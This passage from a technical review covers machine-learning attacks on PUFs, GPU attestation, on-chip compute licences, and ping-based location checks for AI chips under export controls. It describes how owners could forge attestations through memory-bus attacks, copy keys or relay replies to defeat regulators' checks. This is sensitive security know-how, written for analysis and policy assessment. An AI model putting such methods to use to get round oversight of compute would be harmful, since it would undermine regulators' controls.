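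The rows are not a ranking, because the PUFs differ and Ferens and colleagues kept only one result from each paper. The attack on Lockdown would also have failed against a device that released far fewer than 4.8 million CRPs. Some protections have done better. For an attack on a protocol called Deception, the review lists 2 million CRPs, side-channel information and 228 years of computing. Ferens and colleagues nevertheless advise against more research on concealment, because the many proposals resemble one another and the added logic has repeatedly introduced new weaknesses.

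### New physical designs

Other designers have looked for physical behaviour that is harder to learn. One approach puts a liquid-crystal mask in front of the glass-and-epoxy token from 2002. The challenge is an image on the mask, so $n$ pixels allow $2^n$ challenges.

In ordinary optical materials, however, the electric fields of the light from different pixels add, so anyone who has measured the responses to a suitable set of basic images can calculate the response to any combination of them. Rührmair and colleagues showed this in 2013 for measurements without noise. Albright, Gelfand and Dixon (2023), in *Polynomial Bounds for Learning Noisy Optical Physical Unclonable Functions*, proved that the responses can still be learned when the measurements are noisy, even if the material responds slightly nonlinearly to light. They leave open the case of strongly nonlinear materials, in which the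 light substantially changes how the material bends it.

Their comparison with cryptography explains why noise alone gives so little protection. Several modern encryption schemes rely on a problem called Learning With Errors, in which the attacker sees

$$b_i = \langle a_i, s \rangle + e_i \bmod p$$

and has to find the secret $s$. As in the optical token, each observation is a weighted sum plus a small error $e_i$. The difference is "$\bmod\ p$", which keeps only the remainder after division by $p$. Without it, linear regression averages the errors away. With it, a tiny error can turn the largest possible value into the smallest, and nobody knows an efficient way to recover $s$.

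Photonic PUFs put the optics on a chip. In *A Photonic Physically Unclonable Function's Resilience to Multiple-Valued Machine Learning Attacks*, Henderson, Henderson and colleagues (2024) simulated a design with 24 cells, each of which changes the polarisation of light and contributes one response bit. They trained 6,600 neural networks on four simulated PUFs, writing the challenges and responses in different number bases. The networks needed about 1,000 CRPs to do better than chance, and with 100,000 they reached up to 94% accuracy. That makes the PUF roughly as hard to learn as an XOR arbiter PUF with four or five chains.

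The claim of resilience therefore depends on CRPs being hard to collect from an optical device. That is a reasonable assumption for an eavesdropper, but a poor one for the device's owner. In the companion paper, *Designing a Photonic Physically Unclonable Function Having Resilience to Machine Learning Attacks* (2024), the precision of laboratory instruments limited the number of distinct challenges to 212,929. At one a second, an owner could record the responses to all of them in two and a half days and wouldn't need a model. The simulation also had no noise, so it couldn't show how reliably a real device would repeat its answers.

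### Why good scores and failed attacks prove little

A hypothetical chip could have a hidden selection of its 64 challenge bits and report whether the number of ones among them is odd or even. Each CRP would then be a linear equation in 64 unknowns, and an attacker could find the selection from about 66 CRPs by Gaussian elimination. Yet if every chip had a different selection, any two would disagree on exactly half of all challenges, which is ideal uniqueness. Each chip would also give both answers equally often, never make an error, and pass any randomness test on its answers to random challenges. Decision trees and ordinary neural networks would typically learn nothing useful from 80,000 CRPs.

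The usual scores for uniqueness and randomness don't measure how one chip's answers depend on its challenges, which is what a modelling attack learns. A review by Ferens and colleagues lists a multiplexer PUF with 50.01% uniqueness and 49.80% ones among its responses, both close to the ideal 50%. It also lists an attack that predicted this type of PUF with 96.5% accuracy after 15 minutes of training. The photonic PUF's output resembled uniform white noise, and its designers attributed its resilience to this, but a model trained on enough data could still predict it.

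Surviving known attacks is better evidence of resistance, but still weak. According to Fei and colleagues' 2026 framework paper, attacks on delay-based PUFs tend to stay between 50% and 60% accuracy when they fail and jump above 90% when they succeed. A tester who uses slightly too little data therefore gets no sign that a little more would have broken the design. Years without a successful attack are also weak evidence. The interpose PUF lasted two years before being broken, and the heterogeneous feed-forward design, proposed in 2020, lasted four.

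An attack may also fall short because the attacker chose the wrong formula. In *Pitfalls in Machine Learning-based Adversary Modeling for Hardware Systems*, Ganji, Amir and colleagues tested bistable ring PUFs, which are loops of logic gates that settle into one of two states. They modelled these PUFs with a weighted sum like the one used for arbiter PUFs. For a 64-bit PUF on an FPGA, the model reached 92.55% accuracy with 1,000 CRPs and only 93.69% with 10,000. Further tests confirmed that a weighted sum does not describe these PUFs exactly, so more data could not bring the model to full accuracy. Even so, 93% accuracy would be enough to fool many servers.

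Careful designers limit their claims to specific kinds of attack. *Why Attackers Lose* (2017), the paper with the majority-vote proof for XOR PUFs, says only that no "known oracle access attack" can model them in polynomial time. The claim doesn't cover future attacks. It also doesn't cover an owner who physically probes the chip, because an oracle access attack uses only queries and answers.

### What learnability theory says

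A proof of resistance would be better than a list of failed attacks, but learning theory offers only some proofs, and they mostly favour the attacker. Ganji, Tajik and Seifert (2015) objected in *PAC Learning of Arbiter PUFs* that existing attacks relied on trial and error, so nobody could say in advance how many CRPs would be enough or how likely an attack was to succeed.

They used the probably approximately correct (PAC) learning framework. The attacker picks an acceptable error rate $\varepsilon$ and risk of failure $\delta$. A design is efficiently learnable if some algorithm produces, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a model that is wrong on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of challenges. The data and computing time the algorithm needs must grow at most polynomially in the size of the PUF, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$, meaning no faster than some fixed power of these quantities.

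Ganji, Amir and colleagues compare four such bounds for XOR arbiter PUFs with $n$ stages and $k$ chains. The notation $O(\cdot)$ means "up to a constant factor".

| Learning algorithm | Challenges the attacker sees | CRPs that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, a simple method that adjusts weights after each mistake | From any fixed distribution | $O\big((n+1)^k/\varepsilon^3 + \ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon\big)$ |
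| Any, ignoring computing time | Uniformly random | $O\big([k(n+1)(1+\ln(kn+k))\ln(1/\varepsilon)+\ln(1/\delta)]/\varepsilon\big)$ |
| LMN, which approximates the PUF by simple wave-like functions | Uniformly random | $n^{O(k^2/\varepsilon^2)}\ln(1/\delta)$ |
| LearnPoly, for up to about $\log n$ chains | Chosen by the attacker | Polynomial in $n$, $k$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $\log(1/\delta)$ |

For a PUF with 64 stages and seven chains, at 90% accuracy and 99% confidence, the Perceptron bound is about $5 \times 10^{15}$ challenge-response pairs and the bound that ignores computing time is about 75,000, both leaving out constants. The neural network needed 2.4 million. The same PUF can therefore look very secure or easy to attack, depending on which bound a designer quotes.

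If a design is "learnable with polynomially many examples", enlarging it won't make it infeasible to model in the way that lengthening a cryptographic key makes the key infeasible to guess. The owner of a particular chip can't work out from this how many CRPs to collect, because the constants and powers may be huge, and these are upper bounds that a good attack may beat. Conversely, a proof that one algorithm fails does not show that others will. The designers of the Lockdown protocol drew on the Perceptron bound, which becomes exponential when there are too many chains. Ganji, Amir and colleagues object that this bound applies to one algorithm, which must work for every possible distribution of challenges. An attacker who can choose the challenges, as an owner often can, is in a much stronger position.

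An attacker doesn't always need a formula for the design. Ganji, Tajik and colleagues (2016) proved in *Strong Machine Learning Attack against PUFs with No Mathematical Model* that a PUF family is learnable even without an exact mathematical description of it. They also proved that in every PUF some challenge bits influence the response more than others, which a learner can use as a starting point.

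### The 2026 framework

Fei and colleagues set out to measure how predictable a design is without training any model. They define an unpredictability game. A challenger holds a PUF and gives the attacker $N$ randomly chosen CRPs and one new random challenge. The attacker, who has no physical access to the device, predicts the response. The attacker's advantage is the distance from a coin toss:

$$\left|\Pr(\text{correct prediction}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|.$$

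The calculation starts with all the PUFs of that design that a factory might have made. Each CRP rules out the candidates that would have given a different response. The best possible prediction is the response that most of the remaining candidates would give.

In their small example, an arbiter PUF has three weights, each drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Three responses of +1 have shown that

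$$w_1+w_2+w_3>0, \qquad w_1+w_2-w_3>0, \qquad w_1-w_2+w_3>0,$$

and the new challenge gives +1 if $w_1-w_2-w_3>0$. About 15.2% of all candidates satisfy the three conditions, and 10.8% also give +1 to the new challenge. The attacker should therefore predict +1 and will be right $10.8/15.2 \approx 71\%$ of the time (Fei and colleagues give 72%). Adding the last two conditions shows why, since together they imply that $w_1$ is positive.

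No general formula exists for larger cases, so the team uses a Monte Carlo estimate, which relies on random sampling. They simulate over a million PUFs, group those that give identical answers to the $N$ known challenges, and measure how strongly the members of each group agree on their answers to 1,000 new challenges.

- One CRP already tilts the odds. The bias on new challenges was roughly 0.1 to 0.2 for a 64-stage arbiter PUF and 0.02 to 0.04 for a design with a feed-forward loop.
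- Longer chains reduce the advantage, but the benefit levels off beyond 32 stages.
- XOR and feed-forward designs leak less than plain arbiter PUFs. Beyond five chains or three loops, further additions barely lower the advantage.
- The configurable tristate (CT) PUF, which has no published successful attack, also shows a bias after one CRP.

Fei and colleagues' conclusion that the CT PUF is not secure goes further than the last result supports, because a slight bias after one CRP doesn't show how many more CRPs an impostor would need to get past a server. The measure also leaves out computing time, which is probably why it levels off at five chains while real attacks keep needing much more data for each extra chain.

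A more serious limit is that the sampling gives a sound estimate only for a few CRPs. It can't reach the thousands that practical attacks use, although the paper describes runs with 1,000. Each CRP can halve the size of the groups, so after 25 CRPs nearly all of a million candidates of an unpredictable design would be in groups of one, which the procedure discards. Groups of two are misleading because two PUFs that answer at random still agree on half the challenges, and the procedure counts that agreement as predictability.

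In principle, the exact advantage would still be a real bound. No attacker with $N$ random CRPs could do better on average, whatever the algorithm, provided that real chips vary as the simulation assumes. But the bound does not cover attackers who also measure reliability or power. Suppose the attacker in the three-weight example repeats the first challenge and finds that the response keeps flipping. Then $w_1+w_2+w_3$ must be close to zero, and since

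$$w_1-w_2-w_3 = 2w_1-(w_1+w_2+w_3),$$

the new sum is almost exactly $2w_1$, which is positive. The prediction goes from 71% to near certainty without a single new challenge. Power measurements would rule out further candidates in the same way. One could add such measurements to the conditions, but Fei and colleagues do not, so their figures say nothing about how well a PUF would withstand its owner.

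### A 2026 design that claims resistance

*Design and Development of an ML/DL Attack Resistance of RC-Based PUF* (Acharya, Patel and colleagues, 2026) presents a PUF that uses the charging times of resistor-capacitor circuits to turn 32-bit challenges into 32-bit responses. Unlike the photonic PUF, it exists as hardware, and the team collected 80,000 CRPs from it in each of several configurations. They trained five standard models: a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost (which combines many small trees), a neural network and a boosted series of networks. Every model reached 100% accuracy on its training data but only 50% to 53% on new challenges, and none predicted a complete response. Acharya and colleagues conclude that the mapping from challenges to responses is "unlearnable".

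The tests are weak evidence that the PUF resists modelling. About 55% of its response bits were ones, so always answering 1 would have scored 55% and beaten all five models. The team had trained each model until it memorised its data, and the models missed this simple regularity, which a competent attack would have found. The models also received the raw challenge bits, with no formula for the circuit. The paper compares their scores with published figures for other PUFs instead of running the same models on an arbiter PUF. Without that control, the low scores could be due to either a strong PUF or a weak test.

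Acharya and colleagues did not try reliability or side-channel attacks, and they cite an earlier paper for the device's reliability. Reliability matters here because they describe the mapping as "non-deterministic", and responses that changed at every reading would be useless for identification.

The owner may not need a model, because a 32-bit challenge has only about 4.3 billion possible values. If each measurement took no longer than the 32-microsecond pulse that the team used in some configurations, the owner could record every response in 38 hours and store the results in 17 gigabytes.

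## Attestation and usage licences on AI chips

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs can already sign statements about their identity and firmware. Nvidia added this feature for confidential computing, which lets customers process data on a cloud company's machines without the company being able to read it. The full version arrived with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and continues in the newer Blackwell GPUs. A regulator could use the same signatures to check on the company that owns the machines, but that company can open its servers at any time.

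### How a Hopper or Blackwell GPU attests

During manufacture, Nvidia burns a private identity key into the fuses of each H100. It keeps the public half and destroys all copies of the private half, according to its white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023). The mention of copies suggests that the private key exists outside the chip for a time.

When the GPU starts, it runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. As Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) note in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, the signature doesn't show that the firmware is free of flaws or that Nvidia still approves of it. A remote party therefore needs a report of which version is running. The GPU signs this report with a second key, the attestation key, which it generates at each full reset and certifies with the identity key. The exchange then follows the usual steps of remote attestation,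 and Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service acts as the verifier. According to Nertney, this service rejects a nonce it has already processed for the same device, checks that Nvidia has not revoked the certificates, and fetches the reference measurements for that GPU model and driver version.

In Nvidia's design, the customer's software generates the nonce, a random number of at least 128 bits. A regulator would have to supply the nonce, because an owner who chose it could prepare the attestation report in advance. The regulator would also depend heavily on Nvidia, which signs the firmware, certifies the keys, publishes the reference measurements and runs the verification service. Outsiders can check little of this. Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, had to piece the design together from patents, presentations and experiments, because only the driver's kernel module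 is open source. They could not determine which of two processors on the GPU produces the report. Nvidia's patents assign the task to SEC2, a secure processor with exclusive access to the identity key, while a presentation assigns it to the other processor.

Nvidia's papers also limit which physical attacks the design should withstand. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) includes "basic physical attacks", such as attaching a device that reads the traffic on a connection, but excludes "sophisticated physical attacks". One example of an excluded attack, according to Gu and colleagues, is opening the GPU's package and probing the link to its memory. Nvidia does not encrypt the data in that memory because it considers such an attack highly impractical, but it might be practical for an owner with thousands of GPUs and a laboratory.

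The owner can also decline to take part in attestation. Whoever runs the server can switch confidential mode on or off, and Nvidia's threat model excludes denial-of-service attacks. A regulator would therefore have to make attestation reports compulsory and treat a missing report as a possible violation.

A GPU's report covers only part of the system. The GPU works with a confidential virtual machine, an isolated environment on the server's main processor (CPU) that relies on a TEE such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how, on Blackwell systems with Intel CPUs, a remote party checks both an Intel report on the virtual machine and Nvidia's report on the GPU. Claims about the program that used the GPU therefore depend on the CPU's key as well as the Nvidia key used to show that the GPU is genuine. Blackwell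 also encrypts the links between GPUs, which Hopper's multi-GPU mode leaves unencrypted.

### Whether any accelerator uses a PUF

Hopper and Blackwell GPUs derive their identity from fused keys rather than a PUF. No AI accelerator is publicly known to derive its root attestation key from a PUF, though chipmakers publish little about this and one may exist. Synopsys markets its SRAM PUF for data-centre chips but doesn't name an accelerator that contains it.

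The closest documented case is AMD's Versal family, which combines programmable logic with processors and, in some models, AI engines. These chips are not the GPUs that companies use to train large models. AMD's *Black Key* (2021) explains that a PUF on each Versal chip generates a key that encrypts another key. The chip can then store the encrypted key in fuses, and someone who read the fuses would not learn the original. AMD supports the PUF only at a nominal supply voltage of 0.70 volts.

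This protection is optional, since the fuses can also hold the key unencrypted, according to AMD's *eFUSE Key* (2026). *OP-TEE on the Versal Adaptive Compute Acceleration Platform* describes a Versal board for AI work on which software computes a device secret from a fused identifier. Developers can choose whether to include the PUF's key in the calculation. The PUF can also provide a unique identifier, according to AMD's *Device Identification* (2026). In the documented key storage, it serves as a weak PUF.

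### Which learning attacks apply

Modelling attacks do not apply to a fused key or a key derived from a weak PUF, because neither exposes raw responses that an attacker could use to train a model. They would apply to an accelerator that identified itself with a strong PUF, but there is little reason to build such an accelerator, because a chip with tens of billions of transistors has ample room for the circuitry to produce digital signatures.

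Learned side-channel attacks could threaten a fused key and a weak-PUF key about equally. On Nvidia's GPUs, the attestation key signs every report, while the more valuable identity key signs only certificates and so is used less often. This gives the identity key modest protection, because an owner can make it sign again by resetting the GPU as often as they like. The attacks on ECDSA described earlier targeted a microcontroller and relied on training data that a buyer of an H100 would lack, so they do not show that side-channel attacks would work on accelerators, though the threat remains plausible.

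### Licences that the chip checks

An owner can ignore a request for attestation, but a chip that needs a licence would stop or slow down when the licence ran out. O'Gara and colleagues describe a licensing mechanism proposed by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. It has three parts: a signed licence file that permits a certain amount of computation, a meter that counts how much the chip has used, and a throttling action that restricts the chip when it has no valid licence. Intel already sells licences, under the name Intel On Demand, that unlock some functions of its processors.

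The meter could count operations, energy, running time or data transfers. James Petrie, who published a detailed design in 2024, prefers clock cycles because they are easy to count and hard to falsify. A chip running at 1.5 GHz would use up a licence for $10^{15}$ cycles in about 7.7 days. If it performs at most $10^{15}$ operations a second, the licence caps its work at about $6.7 \times 10^{20}$ operations. A training run of $10^{26}$ operations would need at least 150,000 such licences, so the regulator would notice a large project from the number of licences its owner requested.

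Petrie proposes spreading the mechanism across many small security blocks on the chip, each of which would check licences, keep its own usage allowance and control some circuitry that the chip needs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 such mechanisms, gives a size of fewer than 40,000 transistors per block. Ten thousand blocks would use fewer than 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. If an attacker disabled one block, the others would still work, but a flaw in their shared design would affect them all.

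Most parts of a licensing system have to be unalterable rather than secret, as the table shows.

| Part | What it needs to be | What an owner could do if it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Licence provider's private key, kept off the chip | Secret | Issue licences for every chip that accepts the key |
| Provider's public key, stored on the chip | Unalterable | Substitute another key and sign licences with it |
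| Device number | Unalterable | Use one licence on many chips |
| Number of the last licence accepted | Unable to go backwards | Use old licences again |
| Random number that a new licence must match | Unpredictable and not repeated | Collect licences in advance, or reuse one when its number recurs |
| Meter | Accurate and unalterable | Run for longer than the licence allows |
| Throttling circuit | Impossible to bypass | Ignore the licence |

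As with secure boot, the chip holds only a public key, so a side-channel attack on it, with or without machine learning, cannot reveal the private key needed to forge a licence. Machine learning could help an attacker if a model found a pattern in the random numbers. Physical tampering with the meter, the memory or the throttling circuit is a more direct risk. A leak of the licence provider's private key would also be very damaging, because every chip that accepts the matching public key would accept forged licences. That public key is stored in unalterable memory and would be hard to replace unless the chip's designers had included a spare.

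Ansari compares Petrie's blocks with two alternatives. In one, a separate "guarantee processor" sits in a sealed enclosure and monitors all instructions and data passing to and from the AI chip. One enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but an attacker has to defeat only that one target, and nobody has published the effect on performance. The other adapts the H100's existing counters for operations, memory accesses and data transfers. This is the cheapest design and, in Ansari's view, the weakest against an adversary, because Nvidia built the counters for debugging and firmware can access them.

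Nvidia disables its performance counters in full confidential computing mode, because the counts could reveal what a customer is doing. A regulator who wanted both metering and confidentiality would need a meter that only the licensing circuit could read.

None of this is ready to use. Ansari classifies on-chip metering as needing research and development, and cites an assessment that found no working prototypes. CNAS estimated that development would take 18 months to four years. It could then take another four years before enough of the chips were in use.

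### Forged attestations from physical attacks

Researchers have already forged attestations from widely used CPUs without machine learning. They attached a device to the server's memory, which required physical access to the machine but did not require opening the processor.

WireTap, which researchers disclosed on 30 September 2025, obtained a signing key from SGX, an older Intel TEE. According to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the attack required under $1,000 in hardware and under 45 minutes. Intel's own verification software accepted reports forged with the key. The researchers demonstrated the attack against four blockchain networks that relied on SGX. On one network's test version, they used a forged report to join and received a secret that its members share. Intel acknowledges that both WireTap and Battering RAM, another attack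 from 2025, can be used to obtain SGX attestation keys.

TEE.fail followed on 28 October and affected the newer TEEs, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. Its discoverers, quoted by SecurityWeek, say it also breaks Nvidia's GPU attestation, because that relies on the CPU's confidential virtual machine. The attack did not extract a GPU's fused identity key. In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) disclosed *DDRop*, which uses a small, low-cost device installable in minutes. The attack interferes with protected virtual machines on both Intel and AMD platforms and can forge attestation reports on Intel TDX.

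The CPU makers replied that they had not promised to prevent such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research does not change the company's position on them. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it did not plan to provide mitigations. According to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*, Nvidia acknowledged the problem and was preparing a statement.

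These replies leave a gap in Nvidia's scheme. Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against devices that read memory traffic among its goals, and this goal covers CPU memory. But Nvidia relies on Intel and AMD to protect CPU memory, and both companies exclude this attack from their threat models.

Excluding physical attacks from the threat model makes sense for a cloud service. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that the customer distrusts the cloud company as the operator of the software but trusts it not to attack the hardware physically. The paper therefore presents the recent attacks as confirmation that physical attacks belong outside the threat model. A regulator can't make the same assumption when it suspects the company that hosts the hardware.

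### Whether attestation survives physical access

For current CPUs, the evidence supports the conclusion that attestation fails when the owner has physical access to the hardware. The attack equipment is cheap, the forged reports pass verification, and the vendors don't promise to stop the attacks. Fixing the 2025 attacks would require changing the encryption hardware inside the CPU, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for robust hardware fixes is not realistic.

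The physical attacks on CPUs undermine claims about what the whole machine was running, but they don't show that an owner can forge a GPU's signature on its identity and firmware. An H100's memory is inside the same package as the GPU, so an attacker can't reach it by adding a device to a memory slot. If an owner did open the package, the data in that memory would have no further protection, because it is unencrypted.

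Revocation, fresh keys and better packaging might keep attestation useful. But revocation works only after somebody discovers that a key has leaked. A regulator might learn of this through an inspection, or because one chip's identity appeared in two places at once.

Revocation is more useful if a registry assigns each key to one chip. Otherwise, an owner could use a single stolen key to sign reports for any number of machines. With a registry, the owner needs a separate key for each identity that has to give false reports. Even so, at WireTap's 45 minutes each, 10,000 servers would take 7,500 hours of work, or about three months for ten technicians working eight hours a day. That would be a considerable risk for a company that feared informers, but a government could probably manage it. (The calculation assumes that a similar attack exists for the servers in question.)

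Fresh keys help only if the secret behind them is safe. AMD's SEV-SNP processors derive a separate signing key for each firmware version. In simplified form, the key for version $v$ is

$$K_v = F(S, v),$$

where $F$ is a one-way function and $S$ is a root seed inside the chip. An attacker who exploits a flaw in version 3 and learns $K_3$ should be unable to calculate $K_4$, so a firmware update restores trust. But someone who learns $S$ can calculate every key. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting this seed from EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP, using software alone. An owner with the seed could therefore make a chip with outdated firmware appear up to date. On such a chip, no further update can restore trust in keys that come from the same seed.

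An Nvidia GPU regenerates its attestation key deterministically, so a reset doesn't by itself create a new secret. A permanent identity key, fused into the chip, certifies the attestation key. If the identity key leaked, Nvidia could revoke it, but the regulator would then have no trustworthy way to recognise that GPU by its signature.

Better packaging can make the physical attack harder. On 12 November 2026 AMD announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal chips, which it says can protect critical information against sophisticated physical attacks (TechPowerUp, *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*). The protection is on the back of the silicon (Amir 2026, *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*), the side from which laboratories read the SRAM PUFs of older microcontrollers. The announcement shows that a manufacturer can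 add such protection to a commercial chip with AI functions, but it is a vendor's claim about a product for security-critical systems, not a test on a data-centre GPU. Protecting the chip does not protect memory outside it, so a server would also need a sealed enclosure or redesigned memory encryption.

Even with better packaging, an owner could pass off one machine's attestation report as another's. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented an attacker from relaying a genuine machine's report while the data went to a different machine. A valid report is therefore not enough for a regulator to establish which machine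 did the work or where that machine is.

Guards and locked doors can make up for some of the hardware's weaknesses. *TEE Anchor* notes that machines in well-guarded data centres are harder to attack physically, and proposes that the organisation operating a machine vouch for it alongside the chip's report. This helps when a developer rents computing from an independent cloud company that has no reason to help the developer cheat. If the developer owns the data centre, the guards work for the company being checked, so the regulator has to rely on inspections or on hardware that the owner can't profitably open.

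## Verifying where a chip is

An attestation report identifies a chip and its firmware but not the chip's location. A GPU that signs a valid report in Kuala Lumpur would sign the same report in Shenzhen. Export controls depend on the GPU's location, and most researchers who have looked for a way to determine it favour measuring how long the chip takes to reply.

A 2024 IAPS report by Brass and Aarne compares timing with two better-known methods. A chip could calculate its position from GPS signals and report it, or list the mobile masts and wifi routers within range.

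| Method | Accuracy | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| GPS or similar | 3–100 m | Faking the signal costs as little as $200; reception may fail indoors |
| Nearby radio transmitters | 50–500 m | Relies on insecure public infrastructure; usually needs an added antenna |
| Timed replies | 10–1,000 km | Imprecise; needs a network of secure servers |

AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* likewise notes that GPS signals often can't get through data centre walls. Brass and Aarne think the two precise methods are probably secure enough when the owner is very worried about being caught, as a company under strict supervision might be, but they wouldn't rely on these methods if the owner had even a moderate incentive to cheat. Timing is far less precise, but it depends on the speed of light, which the owner can't change.

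### From a delay to a distance

Ping-based location verification has six steps.

1. The regulator, or somebody acting for it, sets up landmark servers at known places. Every later result depends on those places being right and on the servers being secure.
2. A landmark server sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock. Nobody can guess the number, so the chip can't send its reply early.
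3. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns the signature.
4. The server stops the clock when the signature arrives, then checks it against the public key registered for that chip.
5. The server converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.
6. Other landmark servers repeat the exchange. The chip must be somewhere within all of their limits.

If the round trip takes time $T$ and the signal travels no faster than $v$, the distance $d$ between chip and server satisfies

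$$d \le \frac{vT}{2}.$$

The 2 is there because the signal covers the distance twice. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre and 300 km in a vacuum. A 10 ms round trip allows 5 ms each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km if the signal went by fibre. Even at the vacuum speed, it is at most 1,500 km away.

Suppose a chip is registered to a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from a landmark server in Singapore, and the regulator wants to confirm that the chip has not been taken to China. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, and the mainland is farther.

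| Round trip | Limit by fibre | Limit in a vacuum | Could the chip be in Hainan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 ms | 800 km | 1,200 km | No |
| 15 ms | 1,500 km | 2,250 km | Only over a link faster than fibre |
| 25 ms | 2,500 km | 3,750 km | Yes |

A fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one is hardly evidence of where it is. The 25 ms reply might have come from Kuala Lumpur over a congested route. Detours, queues and the signing itself all add time, and each added millisecond raises the fibre limit by 100 km. The chip must still be within that limit, so the server can ask many times and keep the fastest reply. An owner who deliberately delays the replies only makes it seem that the chip could be farther away.

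Brass and Aarne separate the anti-smuggling problem, where the regulator only has to establish that a chip is outside certain countries, from the harder task of finding a chip that could be anywhere. The difficulty depends on how close the chip is to a restricted country's border. Hanoi, for example, is about 140 km from the Chinese border. To rule out China, a chip there would have to answer a landmark server in the same city within about 0.9 ms if signals are assumed to travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, or 1.4 ms at the speed of light in fibre. Signing the response could take that long by itself.

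### Combining several limits

Two landmark servers can locate a chip much more precisely than one. Suppose they stand 1,500 km apart on a flat map, and a signal's round trip to the chip takes 8 ms from the first and 9 ms from the second. If the signals travel at the speed of light in fibre, the chip is within 800 km of the first server and 900 km of the second. The two circles overlap in a lens about 200 km across and 800 km long. If the signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, the same times give a lens about 1,050 km across and 2,050 km long, which could contain several countries. A third server off to one side would rule out part of the lens.

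The circles wouldn't meet if the replies took 4 ms and 5 ms, because the limits in a vacuum would be 600 km and 750 km, and the servers are 1,500 km apart. No single device could have sent both replies at the same moment, so two devices must have the same key. Near-simultaneous requests from distant servers can therefore expose a copied key, but only if both copies answer.

A 10 ms round trip by fibre guarantees only that a chip is within 1,000 km. Regulators could estimate its distance more precisely with an algorithm trained on ordinary internet traffic. Such traffic rarely takes a straight line, so a typical 10 ms round trip might correspond to a chip 500 km away, and the algorithm would report 500 km. But Brass and Aarne point out that a private fibre line avoids the usual congestion and routing, so its signals travel faster and a chip at the end of it would look nearer than it is. They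 give a range of 10 to 1,000 km for the accuracy of timing methods, depending partly on the algorithm used, and the better figures may not hold if the owner is determined to mislead the regulator.

### Whether the right chip replied

In a successful check, the response time is evidence that something replied from within a certain distance, and the signature is evidence that the registered chip sent the reply.

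Commercial and policy proposals similarly separate checking a chip's identity from measuring its distance. In ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, "Ground Truth" servers measure the distance, and the chip's identity is verified separately. (GeoComply sells location checks and would gain if the law required them.) Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* for the Heritage Foundation, describes a scheme in which remote attestation establishes the identity and a separate measurement gives the delay. Such a scheme must also tie the attestation to the delay measurement. Otherwise, one machine could supply the genuine attestation while another, closer to the landmark server, supplied the quick reply.

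Having the chip sign the timed request provides that tie. Suppose the owner puts an ordinary computer next to the landmark server and has it forward each request to a chip in another country. The computer can't produce the signature, so it has to wait for the chip, and the measured time includes the signal's trip there and back. The relayed attestation reports in the TU Dresden research would fail this test if the genuine machine were too far away.

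The test fails once the nearby computer can answer without the chip, using either a copied key, as O'Gara and colleagues warn, or a model that predicts the responses of a strong PUF. The test then measures the distance to that computer, and the registered chip could be anywhere.

| Situation | Did something reply from nearby? | Was it the registered chip? |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works | Yes | Yes |
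| Another device has a copy of the key | Yes | Perhaps not |
| A model predicts the strong PUF that identifies the chip | Yes | Perhaps not |
| The registry lists the wrong public key | Yes | Perhaps not |
| The landmark server is not where the regulator thinks | Perhaps not | Yes |

More landmark servers and better clocks don't help with the middle three rows, because in those cases even perfect timing would give a regulator a very accurate position for the wrong device.

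How much this matters depends on how much effort each false identity takes. With a registry, an owner would need a separate copied key for each smuggled GPU, as with forged attestations, and also equipment near the right landmark servers to use the keys. Faking each chip's identity could take little effort if the chips used a strong PUF, but Nvidia's data-centre GPUs use fused keys instead. Brass and Aarne conclude that a registry would probably make large-scale deception impractical for most non-state adversaries.

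### What the assessments found

Brass and Aarne find that chip companies could add timed location checks soon and cheaply. The method probably needs no new hardware on the chip, and they estimate that a software system would cost less than $1,000,000 to set up and run for several years. Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, writing for CSET in September 2026, were less optimistic. They call the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and believe the shortcomings of location verification have received too little attention.

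The two judgements on cost may be compatible because they cover different systems. Brass and Aarne priced a software scheme for catching smugglers. CSET recommends a central system with an independent operator for the servers and physical inspections to follow up leads. Sending inspectors to data centres abroad will cost more than software.

CSET compared the available methods on whether a regulator can verify the result and on how accurate, secure and easy to repeat each method is. It found timed pings more robust than other electronic ways of locating a chip, and more robust than inventory software, video inspections or having owners mail in chips for examination. Physical inspection was the only other method that CSET considered similarly feasible. Pings cost less than physical inspections and scale better as the number of chips grows, but if a ping raises doubt about a chip's location,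 an inspection can settle it.

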